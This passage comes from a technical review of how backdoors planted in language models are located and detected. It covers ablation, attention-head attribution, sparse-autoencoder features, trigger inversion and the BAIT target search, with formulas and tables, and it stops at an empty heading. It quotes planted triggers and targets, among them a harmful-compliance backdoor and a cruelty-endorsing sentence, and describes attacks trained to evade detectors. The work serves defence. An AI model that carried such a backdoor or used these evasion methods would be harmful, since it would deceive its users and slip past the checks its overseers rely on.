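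Their second technique, PCP ablation, swaps a whole module for a much simpler one. They record the module's activations on a set of inputs and find the principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. They keep one or two of these directions. For an input h, the replacement then computes

f(h) = Σᵢ σᵢ (aᵢ · h) aᵢ

where each aᵢ is a direction and σᵢ is an adjustable scale. The term aᵢ · h measures how much of that direction is present in the input.

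In a toy model, replacing the first MLP with a single direction reproduced the original negativity of 0.35 on triggered inputs. Scaling the direction to 60% removed the negativity, and scaling it to 110% raised the negativity to 0.42. However, the replacement also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

The edits worked less well in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their average outputs lowered the toxicity score with the trigger from 0.29 to 0.12. Two-direction replacements gave a score of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the scales. A score of 0.19 recovers less than half of the lost toxicity, so the two directions hold only part of the mechanism. Even at 0.07, the backdoor was weakened but not removed, since the score without the trigger was 0.01.

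In another experiment, Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP while fine-tuning the model on the poisoned data, and the score with the trigger fell to between 0.12 and 0.14. This happened whether the MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, although the later layers had mattered little in the finished model. They think freezing changes the course of training. Freezing a module could help developers who must train on data they don't trust, but investigators can't assume that a backdoor will be in the same layers from one model to the next.

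### Attention heads as a switch

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Backdoor Attribution*, which appeared at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They planted three behaviours: labelling world news as sport, refusing every request, and complying with harmful requests. None of these is a toxic backdoor in the sense used here, although a model that complies with harmful requests could produce abuse if asked.

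They began with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether the prompt contained the trigger. It was right 90% to 100% of the time from the first layer on. They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Heads are units that work in parallel inside an attention module, and each of the two models has roughly a thousand. For each head, they computed its average output ā on triggered prompts, inserted this into a run on a clean prompt x, and measured how much likelier the planted response y′ became:

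effect = P(y′ | x, head output = ā)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|)

Here |y′| is the number of tokens in the response, and the exponent turns the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token. A head with a large effect helps activate the backdoor even though the prompt contains no trigger.

They tested the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, in two ways. First, they set the heads' outputs to zero. Second, they summed the heads' average outputs into a single "backdoor vector", then subtracted it from the activations on triggered prompts or added it to those on clean prompts. The table gives the attack success rate in each condition, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

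| Model | Planted behaviour | Trigger, no edit | Trigger, 32 heads set to zero | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | Mislabels news | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2 | Refuses everything | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2 | Complies with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Mislabels news | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
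| Qwen-2.5 | Refuses everything | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Complies with harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The paper's main claim is that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, but this holds in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. The vector did better, though it failed to suppress most of the harmful compliance in Qwen.

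Even some of the good results are doubtful. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication of the refusal experiments, found that the original score counted only one exact sentence as a refusal. After the edit to Llama-2's heads, 58 of 256 responses contained some variation on "We are sorry", and these counted as cured although the model was still refusing. The replication used another language model to judge whether each response was a good answer. By that measure, removing heads from Llama-2 had an effect of about 1%, compared with 30% by the original score. The vector's apparent effect fell from 95% to 46% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 28% in Qwen. Removing heads also made both models worse on prompts without the trigger.

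A toxic backdoor would need a test that is at least as careful. A toxicity classifier would detect reworded insults, but a model that produced gibberish instead of insults would also pass as cured.

Yu and colleagues found the backdoor in attention heads, and Lamparth and Reuel found it mostly in early MLPs. These results don't necessarily conflict. Yu and colleagues ranked only heads, so they couldn't have discovered that an MLP mattered more. The two studies also used very different models and behaviours.

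### Features that detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour

Some of the most detailed recent work uses deliberately harmless backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that training a model to produce toxic text or unsafe code to study backdoors raises ethical problems, and that harmful backdoors can degrade a model's behaviour even without the trigger. The Gaperon models, English and French language models whose developers planted triggers during the original training, avoid these problems. Three Latin-looking words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

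*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger takes effect in early layers, 7.5% to 25% of the way through the model. It also found that many of the attention heads that respond to the trigger handle the output language on ordinary text. Of all the heads in either group, 18% to 43% were in both, depending on the model. If toxic backdoors work in a similar way, the trigger would activate a capacity for abuse that clean models also have, and an investigator would find little extra circuitry.

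Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for finer parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is a feature, hⱼ is its strength, and b is a constant. For a given token, almost all the strengths are zero, so researchers can check which features are active when the trigger appears. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gaperon models with one billion and eight billion parameters. They took the activations from the attention modules, the MLPs and the residual stream, the running total to which every module adds its output.

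They compared prompts that contained the trigger with samples of training text and with ordinary translation requests, included to weed out features that respond to French or German in general. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never on the other texts. To test whether the features controlled the language switch, they set the best ones to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the switch disappeared, and added a feature's direction on clean prompts to see whether it caused the switch.

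Features that detected the trigger did not always control the model's output. In layer 15 of the larger model, attention, MLP and residual-stream activations all yielded features with an F1 score of essentially 1 for the French trigger. Setting the attention or MLP features to zero reduced the rate of French by at most two percentage points, and adding them to clean prompts produced French at most 2% of the time. Removing the residual-stream features, however, lowered the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

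For the German trigger, removing residual-stream features lowered the rate from 92% to zero, but adding them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to be enough. In layer 8 of the smaller model, by contrast, adding features could induce French in 98% of clean prompts, but removing features reduced triggered French by only five percentage points.

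These are the best results from many training runs, with 100 prompts per test, so a typical autoencoder would do worse. They still show that a feature can detect a known trigger perfectly yet be useless for repairing the model. A feature can also be active on most triggered prompts without being specific to the trigger. Near the end of the larger model, the top feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on much ordinary text, and it seems to reflect only that the next words will be French.

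### Which steps need the trigger

| Study | Steps that need triggered inputs | Steps that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Any detection at all: the trigger or a close relative must be on the list | Comparing outputs and calling outliers, once the list exists |
| Lamparth and Reuel | Testing modules, fitting the replacements, measuring the remaining toxicity | Measuring toxicity on ordinary prompts |
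| Yu and colleagues | Training the probe, ranking heads, building the vector, choosing the layer | Adding a finished vector to clean prompts |
| Antoun and colleagues | Choosing features, testing whether their removal stops the behaviour | Training an autoencoder on ordinary text, adding features to clean prompts |

Lamparth and Reuel note that PCP ablation doesn't require knowing the trigger, as long as the trigger occurs somewhere in the data used to collect activations. A developer who still has the poisoned training set could meet that condition, but someone with only a downloaded model could not, and would also have no way to check whether an edit had worked.

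Antoun and colleagues came closest to testing a blind search. They trained some autoencoders on text without any examples of the trigger, as an auditor might have to. In layer 15 of the larger model, these autoencoders still contained features that produced French in 91% of clean prompts and German in 93%. But inserting the autoencoder suppressed most of the triggered language switching even with no feature removed, so they couldn't test whether those features carried the trigger's effect. They concluded that such autoencoders can find features for the output language, but that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires examples of the trigger.

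Even this test was only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to try. An auditor without those prompts would have to add tens of thousands of features one at a time and score the output for toxicity. Some features would probably produce abuse in a clean model too, since a model trained on web text can write insults.

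## Trying to reconstruct the trigger: why the search fails in open-ended generation

An investigator who has no triggered input can try to reconstruct the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. This works well on text classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, but the same methods have done only a little better than guessing on models that write free text.

### Inversion in a sentiment classifier

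Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a backdoor makes it call any review positive if the review contains "Fermat". The investigator has the model's weights and 20 or so ordinary reviews of each kind. With only two labels, they can try each one as the target. To test "positive", they insert a candidate trigger t into the negative reviews and compute

L(t) = average over reviews x of −log P(positive | x with t inserted)

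The loss L is close to zero if the model confidently calls every review positive. The investigator searches for the word sequence with the lowest loss, then repeats the search for "negative" using the positive reviews. In a backdoored model, one label should be much easier to reach than the other. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, flag a model if its lowest loss is below a threshold, which they set using models they already know to be clean or backdoored.

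The hard part is finding t, because words can't be changed by small amounts. In an image model, a search can adjust pixels slightly by following the gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a text model, a search can instead adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, but the result usually matches no real word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier with the trigger "immensity". A search over embeddings found one that flipped the classifier's output on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

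### Searching over mixtures of words

The method from the 2022 paper, known as DBS, replaces the unknown token with a mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

e = Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

Here eⱼ is the embedding of token j and αⱼ is its share of the mixture. The shares are positive and add up to 1. The weights wⱼ can take any value, so the search can follow the gradient and change them a little at a time. A mixture is a real token when one share is 1 and the rest are 0.

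The temperature λ controls how evenly the formula spreads the shares. If a vocabulary has three tokens with weights of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.2, the first token has 0.993 and the others have almost nothing, so the mixture is nearly a real token.

Neither a high nor a low temperature works by itself. At a high temperature, the search easily finds mixtures that flip every review, but it finds them in clean models too. Models learn only from real tokens, so their behaviour on a blend of thousands is largely arbitrary. At a low temperature, the mixtures are close to real tokens, but the loss changes so abruptly from one to the next that the search gets stuck on words that don't work.

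DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. At regular intervals it checks the loss. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it raises the temperature fivefold, up to a limit, and adds random noise to the weights so that the search can escape a poor local minimum. DBS can use the loss this way because a planted trigger must have a very small loss, or the backdoor wouldn't work. A search that settles on a large loss has therefore failed and should back up. Most optimisation problems don't allow this check because nobody knows how low the loss can go.

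On more than 1,500 models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, DBS correctly classified 90.5% to 97.5%, depending on the task. Scanning a sentiment model took about 200 seconds. When Shen and colleagues trained backdoors to evade DBS, its accuracy fell to 55% to 65%, but the attack success rate also fell, to 43% to 53%.

### PICCOLO and partial triggers

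PICCOLO, from the same group at Purdue University, deals with two further problems. One is that a word may consist of several tokens. "Immensity", for example, is "im", "men" and "sity" in the model's vocabulary. GBDA, an earlier method that searches over a separate mixture for each token, returned "im", "van" and "duty". Those tokens flipped 70% of the sentences, and no combination of the leading candidates did better.

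PICCOLO mixes whole words instead. It gives a probability to each of about 7,000 common words, then uses a fixed table to convert these into token probabilities. If "immensity" becomes more likely, its three tokens become more likely together, each in the right place. This recovered the trigger. When Liu and colleagues switched back to separate tokens, accuracy on one set of test models fell from 90.7% to 81.9%.

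A search may also recover only part of a long trigger. One competition model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No word or pair of words from it worked reliably. The combination "discern belief commentator" did, but the search ranked "commentator" only 330th among the candidates, and trying every three-word combination of the top 330 would take a great deal of computation.

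PICCOLO first tests the most likely words and pairs, and flags the model if any of them flips more than 90% of the sentences. Otherwise, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the words. It trains a simple linear classifier to tell, from the numbers with which the model summarises a text, whether the text contains that word. It then measures how much each of those numbers influences the label, and computes

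d = Σᵢ θᵢ Iᵢ

where θᵢ is the linear classifier's weight for number i and Iᵢ is the influence of that number. The score is high if the label depends on the same numbers that register the word. For "belief" in the model above, d was 193. The highest score in a comparable clean model was 119, and the threshold is 170. Without this check, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 76.9%, so much of PICCOLO's success comes from recognising fragments, with no need for the complete trigger.

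PICCOLO's accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% across the competition's models. But when the trigger wasn't in its list of 7,000 words, it caught only 53% to 58% of backdoored models. A list that included the trigger words raised this to about 85%.

Both methods work best on short triggers. Liu and colleagues note that a search allowed to insert a long enough sequence easily finds one that flips the model's output for every sentence, even in a clean model.

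### Without a list of labels

A text generator has no short list of labels to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, use the example of a backdoor that makes a model answer "Micheal! He is the best" when somebody asks how to vote. They count this as seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible seven-token targets is

32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹

Trying every possible target at one second each would take about 10²⁴ years. With Gemma-7B's 256,000-token vocabulary, the number of possible targets rises to 7.2 × 10³⁷.

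These figures rule out trying the targets one by one, but a huge search space doesn't by itself make the search fail. Even in a classifier, a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of about 30,000 has some 10²² possibilities. DBS can still search them because the gradient indicates which tokens would make a known label more probable. In a generator, the investigator doesn't know which text should become more likely, and so lacks a target for computing the gradient.

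One answer is to search for the trigger and the target together. Let b be the trigger, a₁ to aₘ the tokens of the target, and x₁ to xₙ a set of ordinary prompts. The joint loss is

L(a, b) = Σᵢ Σₜ −log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, xᵢ with b inserted)

The inner sum adds up the negative log-probability of each target token, given the prompt, the trigger and the target tokens before it. The outer sum adds these totals across all prompts. If each token of a seven-token target has a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.74 per prompt.

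Shen and colleagues name three constraints that make this loss hard to minimise even for someone who knows the target:

- The trigger must consist of real tokens, so the search can't simply follow the gradient.
- The same trigger must work on every prompt. Most automated searches for jailbreaks have an easier task, because they can tailor the input to a single request.
- The target has many tokens, and each one is a separate objective. A model writes each token on the basis of the previous ones, so one wrong token can send the rest of the response in another direction.

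The joint loss also has a problem that better optimisation would not fix. Clean models follow instructions, so a search that can choose both a and b could find an ordinary instruction and its ordinary result. If b is "Ignore the above and write: good morning" and a is "good morning", the loss may be close to zero in a model that nobody has tampered with. A classifier allows few such false positives because the investigator fixes the target in advance.

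### The failed joint search

Shen and colleagues tried a version of the joint search that builds up the target one token at a time. In each phase, the search adjusts the trigger until the model's predictions for the next token agree across all the prompts. It measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. The most likely token then becomes the next token of the target. In phase t, the loss is

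Lₜ(b) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ) + Σᵢ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ −log P(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, xᵢ with b inserted)

where Pᵢ is the distribution over the next token for prompt i. The second part keeps the trigger working for the tokens already chosen. Without it, a change that helped the fifth token could spoil the first four.

Shen and colleagues tested trigger reconstruction on a LLaMA2-7B model in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each, in ten phases of 100. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1. The loss swung up and down throughout, especially when a new phase began. They think that each extra target token makes the loss more rugged, until the gradient no longer gives a useful direction. The procedure could also lock in mistakes,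 because if the search picks a wrong first token, every later phase favors keeping it.

A failure on one model might be bad luck, so they also ran five methods on 122 models with seven or eight billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. Each method searched for a 10-token trigger and a 20-token target, and was scored on how consistently the recovered trigger produced the recovered target.

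| Method | How it searches | Average AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries a batch and keeps the best | 0.62 |
| GBDA | Adjusts a separate, partly random mixture for each token | 0.62 |
| PEZ | Adjusts embeddings, checking them against the nearest real tokens | 0.60 |
| UAT | Estimates from the gradient which real token would lower the loss most | 0.60 |
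| DBS | Adjusts mixtures while lowering the temperature | 0.64 |

The overall average was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best single result was 0.85, for GCG on Gemma-7B, but GCG scored exactly 0.5 on three of the other groups. The original rule counted only exact copies of the recovered target, and almost every model scored zero under it, so Shen and colleagues had to switch to BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts. Even then, the recovered targets had little in common with the planted ones, scoring about 0.2 at best on a scale from 0 to 1.

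These tests are not neutral, because Shen and colleagues designed the joint loss and used the five methods as baselines for their own detector, BAIT, which searches for the hidden output rather than the trigger. A longer search or a better loss might improve the results. But members of the team had built DBS and knew how to run it. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but a drop from over 90% accuracy on classifiers to an AUC of 0.64 on generators is too large to blame on careless tuning alone.

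The trigger for a toxic backdoor can be even harder to reconstruct. The planted targets in this comparison were all fixed sentences, but the abuse of Quillmere has no fixed wording. The next-token predictions can therefore differ from prompt to prompt even when the true trigger is present. The KL term would penalize the true trigger for this variation, and the search could reject it as a result.

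### Using toxicity as the target

An investigator who is worried about abuse doesn't need to know the exact words. They can let a toxicity classifier judge the responses and search for the trigger b that maximises

J(b) = average over prompts x of E[s(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x with b inserted)

where s(y) is the toxicity score of response y, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the responses that the model might write. This removes the 3.4 × 10³¹ targets. In effect, the generator becomes a two-label classifier again, with the labels "toxic" and "civil".

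The search still takes a lot of computation. The gradient doesn't pass through the random sampling of tokens, so the simplest approach is to try candidates and score the results. With 20 prompts and ten responses to each, testing every one-token trigger in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 6.4 million responses, and longer triggers would take more. A faster approach is to choose some common insults and search for inputs that make them more likely. The model's probabilities for a fixed insult have a gradient, and a backdoor that produces varied abuse would probably raise the probability of many insults at once.

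Either approach needs partial triggers to have some effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often set off the backdoors they had planted. But if only the complete trigger works, partial candidates have no more effect than ordinary text, and the search can't measure whether it is getting closer.

The more serious difficulty is accidental triggers, such as requests for insults or the names of widely hated people. A search that rewards toxicity will find these first if they are easier to reach than the planted trigger. The gradient searches on the ToxScreen models failed in a similar way, ending in generic jailbreaks. Classifiers have a milder form of this problem, and the most recent work on inversion deals mainly with that milder form.

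### Separating the trigger from words that fit the target

The word "magnificent" would push a negative review towards "positive" in any competent sentiment model, so this effect isn't evidence of a backdoor. An investigator could exclude such words with a blacklist, but a complete list may not exist, and a long list might exclude part of the trigger.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, and the follow-up paper by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, replace most or all of the blacklist with a penalty. They use language models as classifiers with a fixed set of answers, and rank a candidate trigger z for target label t by its margin:

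Mₜ(z) = average over x of P(true label | x with z) − P(t | x with z)

The margin is −1 if the candidate flips every example with complete confidence. The search ranks all single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then adds another token to each, tries every order, keeps the best 20 again, and so on. The search is greedy, meaning it never goes back to a token it dropped in an earlier round.

Ranking candidates by the margin alone works badly. In one backdoored model, where the trigger was "Tell me seriously", the top tokens for the positive label included "Effective", "adept" and "infectious". "Seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000, so a search that kept only the top 20 would have dropped it. The complete trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token sequences. The margin also did not separate backdoored models from clean ones. The best three-token sequence had a margin of −0.999 in the backdoored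 model and −0.997 in a clean one.

The penalty in the 2026 paper compares two directions in the model's activations. Write φ(x) for the activations at one layer when the model reads example x. For a negative review x and a positive review x′, the penalty is

Cₜ(z) = average over x and x′ of cos(φ(x with z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

The first difference is the change the candidate causes, and the second points from the negative review towards a real positive one. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. "Magnificent" should make a negative review look more like a positive one, so its penalty is high. The planted trigger changes the answer in a different way, so its penalty is low. The search then minimises Mₜ(z) + λCₜ(z), where λ is now a constant that sets the penalty's strength. In the example, this moved "seriously" from 830th to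 2nd and "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th.

The 2025 paper used a simpler cosine penalty and a short blacklist. It tested ten small models, five of them backdoored, and "seriously" was among the top five tokens in all five backdoored models. A plot of the results also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, though Li and colleagues had not set a threshold in advance.

*CSO-LLM* used no blacklist and tested more models, including larger ones with up to four billion parameters. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B models that sort questions into seven topics. The trigger was "Tell me seriously", and the poisoned examples had false labels. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target.

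| Method | Backdoored models found, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 10 | Trigger tokens recovered, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CSO-LLM*, token search | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Same search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| DBS | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all but one of the other settings, the token search found eight to ten of the ten backdoored models, and it never flagged more than two of ten clean ones. DBS did far worse here than in its own paper. Li and colleagues ran DBS themselves, and adapting it to new models may explain part of the gap, but DBS also searched without penalizing words that naturally fit the target. It correctly flagged five backdoored models but also flagged nine of the ten clean ones, so this test gives no evidence that it could tell the two apart.

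The method doesn't need a clean reference model. Li and colleagues choose the layer and penalty strength by making copies of the suspect model, planting their own backdoor in half of them, and keeping the settings that find it best. The main drawback is speed, as the token search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two labels. A version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it doesn't reveal the trigger.

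Li and colleagues also tested triggers chosen to defeat the penalty. The search found all ten models that had one such trigger and none of the ten that had another. In the second group, other words of praise often set off the backdoor too, so it was less well hidden. This matters for toxic backdoors because an attacker may want to use the name of somebody who already attracts a lot of hostile text, and the penalty would push such a name down the list.

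Both papers leave open-ended generation to future work. *CSO-LLM* says the method should extend to fixed answers of several tokens, but calls free generation the most challenging version of the problem. An investigator could try to adapt the penalty by collecting prompts that openly ask for abuse, then penalising candidates that push ordinary prompts in the same direction. This might exclude disguised requests for insults, but it would also exclude the planted trigger if the backdoor works by activating the model's existing capacity for abuse, as the language-switching backdoors seem to do for French and German.

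### Triggers with no fixed words

All of these searches look for something to insert into every prompt, but a dynamic trigger may not be insertable. If a backdoor responds to a formal style, two triggered prompts might have no words in common, and adding the same three words to an ordinary prompt may not make it formal.

The outcome would then depend on which clean samples the investigator chose. Two investigators who start from different reviews are looking for the same word if the trigger is static, such as "Fermat", but if the trigger is a style, the change each sentence needs depends on how it is written. One set of 20 sentences might lead to words that activate the backdoor in most of them, while another set leads to different words. Neither result would describe the trigger, and both could look like accidental triggers that work on a few prompts.

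Some dynamic triggers leave traces in individual words. An attack that uses a sentence pattern as its trigger often produces sentences that begin with "when you" or "if it". These openings are much more common in the poisoned data than in ordinary text, so the classifier learns to associate them with the target. PICCOLO can find such phrases, and Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 90% on these models. DBS reached 95% on the same attack and 100% on one that replaces words with synonyms. Each DBS test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. Both DBS figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they use a threshold fitted to the plotted results.

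Word search can therefore catch a dynamic trigger that has telltale words, at least in a classifier. Gen-Z slang, one of the triggers in ToxScreen, might have such words, but a long sentence or a formal tone might not.

A model that rewrites whole sentences could represent a style more naturally than a list of words can. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) moves in this direction by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to generate triggers. It rewards triggers that flip a classifier's answers to the target label, and identifies that label from how poisoned examples behave during training. An investigator with a downloaded text generator has neither the poisoned examples nor a set of labels.

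## BAIT: searching for the hidden output instead of the trigger

After their joint search for trigger and target failed, Shen and colleagues built BAIT, a detector that searches only for the target. This can work because a model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger will often finish that sentence without the trigger if given the first word.

Suppose the Quillmere backdoor were cruder, so that a secret string made the model write "Only idiots buy Quillmere kettles". In training, the model learns to predict each word of this sentence from everything before it, including the trigger and the sentence's earlier words. Ordinary training text never contains "Only idiots buy", so those three words are enough to predict "Quillmere", and training doesn't teach the model that the rest of the sentence depends on the trigger. If an investigator makes the model begin its answer to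 a question about toasters with "Only", the whole insult may follow even without the trigger.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Shen and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound. Write a₁, …, aₘ for the tokens of the target, ε for the poisoned share of the training examples and |V| for the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the complete target when the prompt contains the trigger, and β the average probability it gives to the correct response for a clean training prompt. Q(t) is the average probability, over all training prompts, that the model writes aₜ when its response already begins with a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. Then, for every t from 2 to m,

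Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

where ≳ means "at least approximately". The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned data.
- Every token of the target is about equally easy for the trained model, with a probability of α^(1/m), and every token of a clean response has a probability of β^(1/m).
- On a clean prompt, all the wrong first tokens are about equally likely.

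For one poisoned LLaMA3-8B model, Shen and colleagues give α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. With that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. Since both are above one half, the next target token should be the most likely token at every step.

The bound follows from Bayes' rule. One training response in 100 is the target, but under the third assumption only about one clean response in 740,000 starts with the target's first token. So a response that starts with this token almost certainly comes from a poisoned example, and a model that has learned these frequencies should continue with the target.

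The third assumption is the least realistic. If the target starts with a common word, such as "We", and 1% of clean responses start with it too, a response that starts with "We" has only about an even chance of being the target. The proof also treats the presence of the trigger as uncertain, although the prompt is part of the model's input and the model could learn to detect the trigger. The theorem is better read as a description of what a model will probably learn than as a guarantee about every backdoored model. Shen and colleagues measured the probabilities in four models and found them close to the bound when the backdoor was strong, but they note that real values can fall below it.

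### How the search works

BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities. The theorem doesn't say how likely the first target token is, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. For each one, it does the following:

1. Put the token at the start of the response to all 20 prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, giving one distribution p.
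3. Compute the self-entropy H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. This is zero if one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.
4. If H is at least 1.0, give up on this first token. If H is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token to the sequence. In between, take the five most likely tokens, run the model one step further with each, and keep the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.
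5. Repeat until the model ends the sequence or it reaches 20 tokens.

The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of the tokens that the search added. BAIT reports the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

Here is the first step for the token "Only", with three prompts and invented probabilities:

| Model | Next token | Toaster question | Soup recipe | History question | Average |
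| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | "two" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Clean | "add" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Clean | "the" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Clean | anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Backdoored | "idiots" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Backdoored | anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The clean model gives one word a fairly high probability on each prompt, but the word changes from prompt to prompt, so its average distribution is spread out. If "anything else" counts as one token, the entropy is 1.31 and BAIT drops "Only". The backdoored model gives the same word a high probability whatever the question. Its entropy is 0.33, so BAIT adds "idiots" and continues. If the later average probabilities are 0.97 for "buy", 0.99 for "Quillmere", 0.98 for "kettles" and 0.96 for ending there, the Q-score is 0.96 and BAIT flags the model.

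Step 4 looks ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One LLaMA2-7B model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the correct token "have" had an average probability of 0.17 over 20 prompts, while "are" had 0.26. A search that always took the top token continued to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. Looking one step ahead identifies the correct token without more prompts, because "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. In tests on two groups of ten models, the search without look-ahead had AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8, and the search with look-ahead had an AUC of 1.0 on both.

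### Cost

Trying every seven-token target would mean testing about 10³¹ sequences. For the same length, BAIT needs at most 3.84 million predictions (32,000 first tokens × 6 further tokens × 20 prompts), plus the look-ahead. A longer target adds steps without multiplying the number of candidates. BAIT also drops most first tokens early, which reduces the number of predictions.

Shen and colleagues scanned LLaMA2-7B models in about five minutes each. Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large, took about 40 minutes. Four larger types of model, with up to 70 billion parameters, took between 53 and 95 minutes. Using the look-ahead at every step was as accurate as using it only at steps selected by their entropy, but took about five times as long.

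### Results on 153 models

The evaluation covered eight architectures from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, along with a few other models, and tested six kinds of attack. One inserts an ordinary trigger phrase, and another needs two phrases in different parts of the prompt. The other four come from earlier papers, and one of these edits the weights directly.

| Models | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
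| Open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two-part trigger | 110 | AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 in each of seven groups |
| Models from TrojAI round 19 | 12 | AUC of 1.00 |
| Larger open models, two-part trigger | 20 | AUC of 1.00 |
| Models for the four attacks from earlier papers | 8 | Flagged all four backdoored models and no clean ones |
| OpenAI models with planted backdoors | 3 | Flagged all three |

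The headline AUC of 0.98 is the average for the first two rows. At the threshold of 0.9, the published rates imply that BAIT found 60 of 61 backdoored models and flagged one of 61 clean models. The targets it recovered were also close to the planted ones, with an average BLEU score above 0.8, so an investigator can read roughly what the attacker planted.

BAIT works without access to the model's weights. For the OpenAI models, it used only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which the company's interface provided, and it recovered two of the three targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" But the investigator must be able to see probabilities and choose how a response begins, so BAIT can't be used on a chat service that returns only finished text.

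Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how BAIT works and trains the model to weaken the link between the target's tokens. With 2% of the training data altered, BAIT did not flag the model, but the backdoor's success rate was only about 5%. Among backdoors with a success rate above 80%, the Q-score stayed above 0.9 until the attacker had altered 40% of the training data, when it fell to 0.89. By then, the model had lost about a third of its score on ordinary tasks and produced the target in 9% of its responses to prompts without the trigger. If the target were abusive text, an ordinary toxicity test would quickly reveal the problem.

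### TrojAI round 19

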